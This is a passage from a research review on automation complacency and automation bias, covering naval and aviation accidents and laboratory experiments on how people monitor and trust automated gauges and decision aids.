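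Some of the reasons began before that night. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and its crew had not helped plan the evening's attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. Planners had not sent the air-defense briefing to every unit. Several jets then changed roles in midair, from attacking targets to defending the ships. The captain told investigators that the change had surprised him and that he had called his superiors to voice concern. By the time the last jets came back, observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

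The carrier group's staff also reacted slowly. Somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the staff's watch took almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement to order a cease-fire. This delay was a serious failure, but it probably made no difference to the first two jets, since both missiles had left the ship within about a minute. The investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot, which would have required him to realize what was happening and get an order through in roughly that minute.

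Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that the investigators criticized people at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. Of the three cases, this comes closest to what the causal claim predicts. The crew was under heavy load because the Houthis had responded to the attack with drones and missiles sooner than expected, while jets were returning and a helicopter was landing. The crew trusted a display that was wrong, or at least incomplete, and neglected correct information.

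A simpler explanation for the trust, though, is that nobody had told the operators the equipment was broken, and they might have relied on it on a quiet night too. Overload could still have contributed, for example if the outgoing watch was too busy to brief the incoming one properly, but this is not in the published accounts. The investigators thought "physiological and psychological factors" might have reduced the watch's grasp of events, which could mean overload, fatigue or several other things.

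The Navy blacked out much of the report, so it is also hard to tell which correct information the crew neglected. The case resembles the Vincennes if the information was on a screen that nobody read, but the failure was one of teamwork if it was in radio calls that nobody passed on. In its summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command suggests that teamwork failed, blaming too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", which means sailors speaking up firmly when they see a mistake. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment.

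The other investigations in the same release lend some support to the teamwork explanation. In February 2025, the Truman collided with a merchant ship near the Suez Canal. The Washington Times reports that the carrier was going 19 knots in dense traffic, where 7 or 8 was recommended, and that investigators blamed poor seamanship, training and communication. Poor communication also contributed to the loss of a jet that rolled off the carrier during a sharp turn. Neither accident seems to have had much to do with trusting a computer, so the group's displays were not the only cause of its poor communication.

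### What airline pilots told NASA

Surveys can reach ordinary crews as well as the few involved in accidents. The best-known survey of early glass-cockpit pilots is Earl Wiener's *Human Factors of Advanced Technology ("Glass Cockpit") Transport Aircraft*, which NASA published in 1989. Wiener, a human-factors researcher at the University of Miami, spent about three years studying well over a hundred volunteers who flew the Boeing 757 at two US airlines. They completed two rounds of questionnaires, rating their agreement with statements about the aircraft and describing errors they had made or seen. Wiener also interviewed pilots.

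Most of the pilots surveyed liked the aircraft. About 55% said the automation still sometimes surprised them, including many who had flown the aircraft for more than a year. Wiener found that pilots typically asked what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next.

The pilots split about evenly on whether automation had reduced their workload. They said it saved effort in cruise, when they had little to do anyway, but added work near the airport, where a late change of runway could mean typing new instructions into the computer while descending through busy airspace. Wiener called this "clumsy automation". It partly supports the causal claim by showing how a computer can add work at the worst time.

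But some pilots said that when they got busy, they switched off the more advanced features and flew in a simpler mode. This lower reliance on automation matches Sinaiko's 1972 observation that people overrode the computer more often under heavy loads.

Pilots in a survey like this can report only the surprises they noticed. A pilot who trusted a wrong display and landed safely without finding out would have had nothing to report, so a more complacent group might even have reported fewer surprises. The pilots were also volunteers, and people with strong opinions about automation may have been more likely to volunteer. The survey is decent evidence about how the work felt in the 1980s, but it can't show how often crews relied on automation when they shouldn't have.

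### Glass and dials in light aircraft

If glass cockpits cause more errors than they prevent, aircraft that have them should crash more often. The NTSB's 2010 study *Introduction of Glass Cockpit Avionics into Light Aircraft* tested this by comparing single-engine piston aircraft built between 2002 and 2006, of which 5,516 had glass cockpits and 2,848 had conventional dials. Manufacturers were switching from dials to screens in those years, which let the study compare otherwise similar aircraft.

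From 2002 to 2008, the two groups had 266 accidents.

| | Glass cockpits | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents | 39 | 23 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 31% | 16% |

The glass-cockpit aircraft had fewer accidents in total, but their accidents were about twice as likely to be fatal. For 2006 and 2007, the NTSB calculated accident rates using a survey of owners' flight hours. The glass-cockpit group had a lower total accident rate, but its fatal accident rate was 1.03 per 100,000 flight hours, against 0.43 for the conventional group. The board concluded that glass cockpits had not yet measurably improved safety.

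Owners used the two groups of aircraft differently, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the screens caused the deaths. Flight schools used the conventional aircraft more for training, which involves short flights and many practice landings. A botched landing often damages the plane without killing anyone. Owners of glass-cockpit aircraft made more long personal and business trips, often alone and under instrument flight rules, and accidents on those trips tend to be worse.

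Such differences could account for the whole gap. Suppose that long trips have 1.5 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours and training flights have 0.3, whatever instruments the plane has. If long trips make up 60% of the glass group's hours and 10% of the conventional group's, and training flights make up the rest, the fatal accident rates would be 1.02 and 0.42, almost exactly what the NTSB found. These inputs are invented, and the real difference in use may have been smaller. But nobody can tell from the two overall rates whether the screens made flying safer, more dangerous or neither. Pilots might also have taken harder trips because the screens made them feel capable of it, in which case the screens would be partly responsible for the difference in use.

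Accident pilots in the glass group also tended to be older, with more flight hours and higher qualifications, which makes inexperience a less likely explanation for their fatal accidents. The study did not measure how much information pilots had to handle or how often they cross-checked their instruments, so even a fair comparison of crash rates would have tested the hardware as a whole, not the effect of information overload.

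### Why accident records cannot isolate overload

Readers already know how these accidents ended, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was. The table of cues from the Royal Majesty takes a minute to read and every row points to the same conclusion, but the officers met those cues over more than three hours, among many other sights and sounds that meant nothing. The Gettysburg's investigators judged the captain's decision against the "totality" of the information available to him, which they had months to assemble.

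Some errors can be faulted despite the risk of hindsight bias. The Royal Majesty's master had ordered his officers to report any buoy they failed to see, so the second officer broke a rule that was clear before anyone knew the result. Where standards were set in advance, judging people by them is a reasonable way to limit the bias. This works less well for the decision to fire on an unidentified aircraft, because a captain who waits too long can lose the ship.

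Selection is a more serious problem for the claim about overload. Investigators mostly study errors that ended in disaster, and errors are more likely to end in disaster in dangerous places, where crews also tend to be busy. Suppose crews neglect a correct display on 1% of watches, however busy they are. They would then do so on 10 of 1,000 busy watches and 90 of 9,000 quiet ones. If half of the errors on busy watches lead to disaster, but only 1 in 90 on quiet watches, there will be five disasters among busy crews and one among quiet crews. Someone who read only the six accident reports would conclude that overload was the main cause, although in this example it had no effect on how often crews neglected the display.

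The successes that would correct this impression are mostly missing from the record. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF software problem was not confined to the Gettysburg or even to cruisers, and that more than 30 warships had taken part in the fighting. The War Zone reports that the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown fixing Aegis deficiencies. Crews on other ships presumably dealt with similar faults under similar pressure without shooting down their own aircraft. There is no comparable public report on how they managed, though one would be very useful.

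To calculate a rate, researchers also need exposure data, a count of the occasions when an error could have happened. The choice of what to count can change the result greatly. The two Patriot shootdowns were 18% of engagements but about 1 in 20,000 coalition sorties, and the Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Engagements are the natural count for asking how often a decision to fire was mistaken, and chances to observe a friendly aircraft are the natural count for asking how often the system misidentified one. A rate for overload would require a count of the moments when a crew was overloaded and could have checked its displays, which nobody has recorded.

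Investigators usually have to guess at a crew's workload from the timeline and what the survivors remember, and they are more likely to describe a crew as overloaded if it missed something. Workload also rises along with fear, noise, tiredness and equipment failure. On the Gettysburg, a recent watch change, an undisclosed fault and an enemy attack coincided, so no analysis of that night alone can show which of them mattered most.

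Investigators' explanations also draw on psychological theory. The NTSB cited laboratory research on poor monitoring of reliable automation to explain what the Royal Majesty's officers did. That was sensible, but a researcher who then cites the grounding as evidence for the same theory is partly counting the laboratory results twice.

Even as a single case, the Royal Majesty shows that severe over-reliance can happen without overload. The Vincennes shows that an overloaded crew can fail by using its computer too little.

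## Laboratory experiments on monitoring automated systems

Experiments can supply some of the counts that accident records lack, because the researchers decide when the automation will fail. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used this method and reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. They measured complacency by how many failures people missed and how slowly they reacted, not by how often they looked.

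### The 1993 experiments

Forty people took part in two experiments on a desktop computer. The first, already described in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), involved 24 adults aged 19 to 43. Each did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the center of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four engine gauges, whose pointers normally wavered around the middle of the scale.

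Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauge pointers shifted away from the middle. The automation usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had to notice the pointer and press the key for that gauge. If the person didn't respond within ten seconds, the gauge reset and the computer recorded a miss.

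For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half the participants and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For a second group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The automation therefore caught about 72% of faults on average in both groups, which differed only in whether reliability changed over time. Everyone completed four 30-minute sessions.

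The groups did about equally well in the first ten minutes. After that, the variable-reliability group did significantly better in every ten-minute block. It soon caught more than 80% of the failures, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters shut the automation off, so people had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up.

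The researchers had predicted this gap from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person accepts a first impression uncritically and doesn't reconsider it when the same thing comes up again. People have no reason to revise their first impression of automation that always performs equally well, but they do have one when it gets noticeably worse every other ten minutes.

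The experimenters' instructions make the low detection rate harder to interpret. After a practice period in which participants gave all three tasks equal attention, the experimenters told them that the gauges would now be automated and that they should focus on the other two tasks. They also warned participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed. A participant who seldom looked at the gauges was therefore partly following instructions. This makes the experiment a poor guide to how often people neglect automation when nobody has told them to focus on something else, though it can't explain the gap between the groups, because both received the same instructions.

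Surprisingly, within the constant-reliability group, the quality of the automation made no significant difference to the share of failures people caught. People with the worse automation had seven failures to catch every ten minutes, compared with two for people with the better automation. Each look at the gauges was therefore much more likely to reveal a failure when the automation was worse, so on a cost-benefit account people with the worse automation should have looked more often and caught a larger share. Langer's idea explains the result better. However, the 24 people were divided among four schedules, with only about six on each.

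### Repeating the experiment

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges from the edge of the screen to the center to test whether their position had caused people to miss failures. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, reports that the move did not help and that people still monitored poorly when reliability was constant and well when it varied. The experiment left out the constant, low-reliability schedule because earlier participants had done equally badly on both constant schedules, so it could not show whether that surprising result would replicate.

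The original finding did not hold up in an independent replication. Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto followed the original method as closely as they could with 24 new participants, and reported the results in *HPSAA II (Human Performance, Situation Awareness and Automation) Technology Conference*, the proceedings edited by Vincenzi (2004). People with constant, highly reliable automation again caught the fewest failures, but those with constant, unreliable automation did about as well as those whose automation varied. Bagheri and Jamieson suspected that some difference in procedure explained the discrepancy, since they could not obtain every detail of the original method.

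If the replication is right, automation with constant reliability impairs monitoring mainly when that reliability is high. This is less striking than the original claim but more relevant to cockpits, where automation is very reliable. The rarity of failures cannot fully explain the effect, though. In its most reliable blocks, the variable automation left people two failures to catch, the same number as the constant, highly reliable automation, yet people on the variable schedule caught more of them.

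### When monitoring is the only task

In their second experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people monitor the gauges without the joystick or the fuel tanks. Participants caught the failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. So the faults were not hard to see, and constant reliability led people to miss them only when they also had other tasks to do.

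The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments had different participants. Also, when people catch nearly everything, the reliability schedule can have little measurable effect. But an older result points to the same conclusion. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people do a simulated air traffic control task for two hours with an automated aid that failed twice. People responded slowly to the first failure but faster to the second, and showed little sign of complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was because the session was short and the participants had only one task. The second reason is much more convincing, since the 1993 effect appeared after about 20 minutes.

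Another experiment in the 1992 report suggests that automation freed some attention and that people used at least part of it for their remaining work. When the computer took over the joystick task for ten minutes, people became better at monitoring the gauges by hand, though the benefit shrank with practice. They were also supposed to watch the automated task for small irregularities and report them afterward. They reported 50% of them when the joystick task was automated, 40% when gauge monitoring was, and 25% when the fuel task was.

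These results support the attentional account of complacency more than the claim that information overload causes over-reliance. Everyone in the first experiment had the same three tasks, and the people with variable automation caught most of the failures, so the combined workload was manageable. The people with constant automation presumably could have caught as many but were looking or thinking elsewhere, which is not overload in the strict sense.

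The attentional account fits the Royal Majesty's officers poorly, since they had few competing tasks. Their long experience with a reliable GPS may have mattered more.

### A failure that happens once

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiments failed once every five minutes on average. A participant on the constant, high-reliability schedule had encountered 20 failures by the time the experimenters shut the automation off. An airline pilot may go years without seeing a particular system fail.

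Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions by having the automation fail only once in a session. People who had other tasks often missed the failure, and were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. They also examined the effects of the system's reliability and of how complex it was to monitor.

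Rare failures are more realistic but much harder to study, because each participant provides only one yes-or-no result. If 10 out of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Giving each person more failures doesn't solve this, because someone who has just seen the automation fail is likely to be more suspicious of it. Perhaps for this reason, Thackray and Touchstone's participants reacted faster to the second failure.

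It's also unclear how to extrapolate from a system that fails every five minutes to one that fails every five years. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could limit performance even when automation is 99% to 100% reliable. This is plausible, and the Royal Majesty is an example. But checking less is partly reasonable when failures are that rare.

### Pilots

Parasuraman and Manzey thought that experts could also become complacent, but some of the experiments with pilots tested something slightly different or used pilots with little experience.

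Prinzel recruited 30 people for a similar set of tasks. Six had a pilot certificate, 20 were training for one, and four had spent a lot of time with Microsoft Flight Simulator. None had more than 110 hours of flight experience, so they were not experts. Prinzel divided them into two groups by self-efficacy, meaning how confident they were of doing well at monitoring. The groups had performed equally well on an earlier monitoring test, so they differed in confidence but apparently not in ability.

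The confident group monitored better, scoring an average of 0.89 against 0.74 for the less confident group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Someone who raised no false alarms would get these scores by catching 78% and 48% of the failures. The less confident people did worse than everyone else only when the automation's reliability was constant, and Prinzel concluded that only they had become complacent.

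The people who doubted their own monitoring monitored least well, which is a little surprising because someone who expects to miss things might look more carefully. Prinzel's explanation was that they were more inclined to trust the automation. They were also more willing to hand over the joystick task when the workload rose, and under those conditions they monitored better than the confident group.

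The psychologist Victor Riley studied whether people would keep using an automated aid after it began to fail. Gawron (2019) reports in *Nothing Can Go Wrong* that in Riley's first experiments, with undergraduates, the proportion of people using the aid did not fall after a failure. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it for as long as it was failing, while the rest stopped at some point. Riley's participants could choose whether to use the aid, whereas those in the 1993 experiments had to work with automation that was always on, so the two designs may measure different weaknesses.

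### Where people looked

The detection rates above don't show whether people who missed a failure had looked at the gauge. To apply Moray and Inagaki's standard, researchers need to know how often people look. Parasuraman and colleagues informally watched some participants' eye movements and noticed no major difference between the groups.

Bagheri and Jamieson used an eye tracker, sampling 30 times a second, to measure the average time between each participant's looks at the gauges. People with constant, highly reliable automation went significantly longer between looks than people on the other three schedules. Across the experiment, longer gaps were correlated with fewer detected failures (r = −0.57), a link that had previously been a guess.

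Even so, Bagheri and Jamieson doubted that these people were complacent, for two reasons. First, the gaps between their looks grew for the first half hour but then shrank toward those of the other groups. If complacency builds up through long experience with reliable automation, the gaps should have kept growing, or at least stayed long. Similarly, in *A Sampling Model*, people with constantly reliable automation monitored more efficiently as time went on.

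This is a good reason to doubt that complacency simply accumulates, but the evidence is thin. The groups did not differ significantly in how they changed over time, so the narrowing may be partly due to chance. Detection rates did not show the same change. If people were looking more often without catching many more failures, some may have been looking at the gauges without taking them in, which would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's model quite well.

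The second reason was trust. People with the highly reliable automation did not report trusting it significantly more than the others did, but the test had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference, so this result is weak evidence that there was none. Across participants, those who trusted the automation more tended to go longer between looks and to catch fewer failures. These correlations were moderate, but they are consistent with trust contributing to poor monitoring.

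Deciding how often people should have looked is harder. Each fault lasted 10 seconds, so a person who glanced at the gauges every 10 seconds could in principle catch every fault, while one who glanced every 20 seconds would catch half. The table shows how many faults a person would catch in 10 minutes, assuming evenly spaced glances and instant recognition.

| Time between looks | Looks in 10 minutes | Caught, if the automation misses 2 | Caught, if the automation misses 7 |
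|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | 2 | 7 |
| 20 seconds | 30 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 40 seconds | 15 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

Looking 60 times instead of 30 would catch one more failure with the reliable automation and three or four more with the unreliable automation, so it makes sense to look less often when the automation is reliable. By the same reasoning, people with variable automation should have looked less often when it was reliable, and some of their success during those periods may have come from checking more than was worthwhile.

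But whether one more caught failure is worth 30 more looks depends on how much a missed failure matters compared with a drifting target or a low fuel tank. The participants had to treat the three tasks as equally important, which does not establish how much each kind of error matters. Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that more general conclusions would require a comparison with an optimal rate of looking, which they did not make.

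People with reliable automation did not score significantly differently from anyone else on the joystick and fuel tasks. This counts against the idea that they were sensibly looking at the gauges less in order to do those tasks better, which should have raised their scores. With six people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit, but people seem to have gained little from looking at the gauges less.

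The replication confirms the main behavior reported in 1993, at least for highly reliable automation, and shows that participants looked less when it occurred. It does not establish whether they looked too little, and so whether "complacency" was the right word.

*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (*Human Factors*, 2025) reports an experiment in which people performed a simulated air traffic control task with two kinds of automation. A simpler function highlighted aircraft that might be in conflict, and a more advanced one did more of the work. People were worse at noticing that the advanced automation had failed when the highlighting failed too, which suggests that they relied too much on the highlighting to direct their attention. Someone in that position might watch the screen constantly and still miss a conflict because nothing has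 drawn their eye to the right pair of aircraft.

### Complacency as a personal trait

An airline or a navy might want to identify in advance anyone more prone to complacency than others. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, developed a questionnaire for this, the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, and gave it to 139 undergraduates. People rate each of its 20 statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Four statements are filler, and the total on the other 16 can range from 16 to 80. The students averaged about 58.

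The statements are mostly about everyday machines of the early 1990s. One is that the respondent would feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Others are about programming a VCR, looking up library books by computer and having a tumor removed by computer-aided laser surgery. People's answers were consistent with each other, and 44 students who repeated the questionnaire three months later got similar scores.

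This shows that the scale measures something stable, but not that it measures complacency. Automatic landing systems have made flying safer, so a person might agree that they have without being complacent. Singh and colleagues said that the scale measured a potential for complacency, and that complacent behavior might occur only when a person with that potential also faced conditions such as heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

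The first attempts to predict behavior from the scale had mixed success. *Individual-Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* compared 24 non-pilots' scores on the scale and on other individual measures with how well they monitored the automated gauges. Singh and colleagues found a relationship between complacency potential and poor monitoring that Prinzel describes as "modest".

In 2001 Prinzel and three colleagues tested 40 undergraduates in two 40-minute sessions. According to Gawron, those who scored above the median on the complacency scale monitored the automation worse than the others. They also did worse at the joystick task, which was not automated. Trusting automation too much does not explain that second result, so the high scorers may have been generally less attentive or less motivated.

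Results from the other questionnaires in that experiment were consistent with this. Scores on the complacency scale correlated at 0.60 with a measure of how easily people get bored, and at 0.71 with a measure of everyday lapses, such as failing to notice road signs. The second correlation means that the complacency and lapses scales shared about half of their variation, so the lapses scale might be nearly as useful for identifying operators who would miss things.

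In the master's thesis *An Examination of Individual Differences in Monitoring for Automation Failures* (2001), DeVries also concluded that personality influences who becomes complacent. But DeVries was one of Prinzel's three colleagues, and the thesis probably describes the same experiment, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

Researchers have since written a questionnaire that covers monitoring more directly. In an early test, it predicted how people said they would behave in hypothetical situations, which the older scale did not. That is an improvement, but the test did not measure how people behave after two hours in front of a screen. For now, neither questionnaire seems good enough for choosing crews.

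### From students to crews

By 2000 the psychologists Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky were confident enough in this research to build a computer model of complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* overstates the evidence when it describes the circumstances in which complacency occurs as "empirically well understood". The experiments had shown fairly well when students miss failures on a particular set of simulated gauges, but the students' situation differed from a real crew's in several ways.

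Some of the differences probably made laboratory participants monitor worse than a crew would. Missing a failure had no consequences for them because the gauge reset itself, and Bagheri and Jamieson's participants did not learn that they had missed one. In the cost-benefit formula, the loss avoided by a check was close to zero. Participants also had about ten minutes of practice and no colleague to help them, and in 1993 they were instructed to focus on something else.

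Other differences probably made the participants monitor better. The experimenters had told them that the automation would sometimes fail, and it did so every few minutes. Four half-hour sessions were also too short for anyone to become as used to uneventful operation as the Royal Majesty's officers had in three years. Some differences therefore probably improved monitoring while others worsened it, and there is no good way to work out which matter more. For this reason, the detection rates from these experiments should not be used to estimate how often real crews miss failures.

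The finding about competing tasks has some support from outside the laboratory. Debra Jones and Mica Endsley analyzed 143 incidents reported to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1986 and 1992. According to Gawron, the most common problem was that people failed to monitor something, and the most common reason was that another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common category. But the people who filed these reports were explaining their own mistakes, and a pilot who missed a reading while doing something else may find it more natural to blame the other task than to say they trusted the computer.

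## Experiments with decision aids that give wrong advice

In the gauge experiments, the automation failed by missing a fault. A decision aid, which tells people what to do, can also fail by giving a wrong instruction. Someone who notices every instruction promptly can still make a mistake by obeying a wrong one. Psychologists began testing such aids in the 1990s. In some later experiments, a computer logged which readings people opened before they decided, so the researchers could tell who had checked the aid's advice.

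### The engine that was not on fire

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had glass-cockpit pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors, including one with a false fire warning. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes what appear to be the same trials, in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While preparing the pilots, the experimenters reminded them of five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alerting display then falsely warned of a fire, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down.

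The carelessness of a few individuals is a poor explanation for a choice that nearly everyone makes. Shutting down the engine is also not necessarily foolish, because an airliner can usually keep flying after losing one engine, whereas a real fire could destroy it. If ignoring a real fire is 50 times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine, a pilot should shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above about 2%. A message from a reliable system easily puts the chance above that level. Acting on the message alone is harder to defend when five other indicators could have settled the question.

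Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, reports that the pilots "remembered" several indicators, besides the message, that had confirmed the fire, and gave these as their reason for shutting down the engine. None of those indicators had been present. Mosier calls this *phantom memory* and says it appeared in both the 1998 experiment and a later one, published in 2001.

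This could have happened in at least three ways. The pilots may have glanced at the indicators and seen what they expected to see. They may not have looked at all, and later reconstructed the memory from what an engine fire normally looks like. Or they may have been defending their decision to the experimenters. Mosier favors the first explanation, and suggests that experience can make the problem worse because experienced pilots have firmer expectations. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing them with pilots who had never learned what an engine fire looks like.

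Whatever the cause, phantom memory is a serious problem for accident investigators. Without a recording of the displays, anyone who interviewed these pilots would have concluded that they had verified the warning. Many of the Vincennes's crew were just as mistaken about the airliner's altitude, and investigators found out only because the ship's tapes survived.

Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable makes people careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable.

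### The same task with and without an aid

To find out whether an aid causes errors, experimenters need to compare people who use it with people who do the same task without it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made this comparison in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had warned the aided students that the aid could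 fail in both ways but the gauges and the map were always right.

Of the six events the aid did not announce, students without an aid missed an average of 0.18, while students with one missed 2.44. Both groups faced identical events, so this is strong evidence that the aid caused most of these omission errors. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none.

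The participants underrated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but they guessed 81% on average, so overrating it does not explain why they relied on it. People can evidently rely on an aid that they believe fails about one time in five, even when they could check it by glancing at the gauge.

Even so, students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often tended to obey fewer of them (r = −0.44). Skitka's text reverses this relationship, as if the students who considered the aid most reliable had made the fewest errors, but that seems to be a slip. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. The students answered these questions after the flights, however, so some may have been explaining their behavior instead of reporting what had caused it.

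The aided students did not follow the joystick target better than the others, and they found the work just as difficult. Like Bagheri and Jamieson's participants, they seem to have done little better on their other work by leaving the monitoring to the automation.

### More right answers and new mistakes

Despite these errors, the students with the aid did better overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses in each group.

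| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid gained its users about eleven events and cost them about six. (The unaided group's perfect score on the wrong-instruction events, which follows from the other figures by subtraction, probably reflects the scoring. Students who received no instructions could not obey a wrong one.)

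On this task, having the aid raised the chance of a correct response by about 13 percentage points when the aid was right and lowered it by about 52 points when the aid was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other error rates, the aid would increase the total number of correct responses only if it was wrong on fewer than about one event in five. They might not, because people may check a less reliable aid more.

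Counting correct responses also treats every mistake as equally bad. If a mistake on an event where the aid fails is more than about 1.8 times as bad as a mistake on any other event, the aid in this experiment does more harm than good. That could easily happen in a cockpit, where the situations designers failed to anticipate may also be the most dangerous.

This may explain why the two accounts of the experiment appear to conflict. According to the published abstract by Skitka and colleagues, people without an aid outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. In the NASA report's figures, they did so only on the events where the aid failed. A reader who knows only the abstract could wrongly conclude that the students would have been better off without the aid.

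Pilots show a similar pattern. In an experiment that Sarter and Schroeder published in 2001, pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tail, which call for different responses. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that an aid considerably increased the number of correct decisions when its information was accurate. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than without an aid, mainly because they followed it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Wrong information did more damage when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the type of icing.

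Radiologists, too, read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gives them a wrong recommendation, and this happens at every level of experience.

### A second pair of eyes

Skitka tested whether a second crew member, like the second pilot in an airliner, would notice what the first had missed. Of the 144 students in the experiment, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the one in the role of pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and neither number differed significantly between pairs and students working alone.

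Someone who misses 1.85 of six events misses about 31% of them. If two such people watched independently, they would both miss the same event only about 10% of the time, or 0.6 events out of six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.6. So the second person added much less than an independent check would have, probably because both people were waiting for the same aid to alert them.

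People also tend to make less effort in a group, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

The experiment was a fairly weak test of a real copilot, though. The second student was given 75 multiplication problems to simulate a copilot's other duties, and neither student was trained to cross-check a partner. NASA ran a companion experiment with real two-pilot crews, who made the same kinds of errors, but it had no solo pilots for comparison. A second pilot therefore does not eliminate these errors, but the two experiments cannot show how much a well-trained one reduces them.

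### Did they look?

A pilot who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the evidence against it, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka used written scenarios to try to distinguish these explanations. Seventy students imagined flying an airliner, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer recommended shutting down the first engine, but the gauges showed that the second was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each with different figures for the reliability of the computer and the gauges.

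They showed no preference for the computer, averaging 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer). Most of them chose the more reliable source. Skitka also found no general preference for the computer in similar stories about a car and a nuclear reactor, and concluded that people make commission errors because they fail to check, not because they discount what they find.

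The scenarios don't fully support the conclusion. The students had both readings in front of them, knew exactly how reliable each source was, and had no other tasks. The results show that people can weigh a computer's advice fairly under ideal conditions, but a pilot in a noisy cockpit may misjudge a gauge reading or look at it without taking it in.

In the reactor story, students tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting the reactor down, whether it was the computer or the gauges, and they did so more strongly when a failure to act could release radioactivity. People may therefore follow a computer's wrong instructions partly because they prefer to act when doing nothing could be disastrous. The false fire warning came from a computer and also called for urgent action, so the pilots' response can't show which of the two mattered more.

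### What the logs recorded

Better evidence came from a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology, which had participants supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The readings they needed, such as tank levels and gas flows, stayed hidden until they clicked on them and then appeared for only ten seconds, so the computer could record which ones each person had opened. When something broke, an automated aid usually sounded an alarm and offered a diagnosis. The participants were engineering students who had spent hours learning to diagnose the faults themselves, and the experimenters had told them to check the aid's diagnoses because the aid could be wrong.

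Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, analyzed 23 of these students. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the last of 14 faults, and 74% of the students accepted it. About 80% of those who accepted it had not opened all the readings they needed to check it, while the other 20% had.

During the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, the students who later followed its wrong advice opened 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% among those who caught the error. This partly answers Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint that complacency is a circular explanation, because the computer recorded how much the students checked before any of them followed the wrong advice, and low rates of checking helped to predict who would do so.

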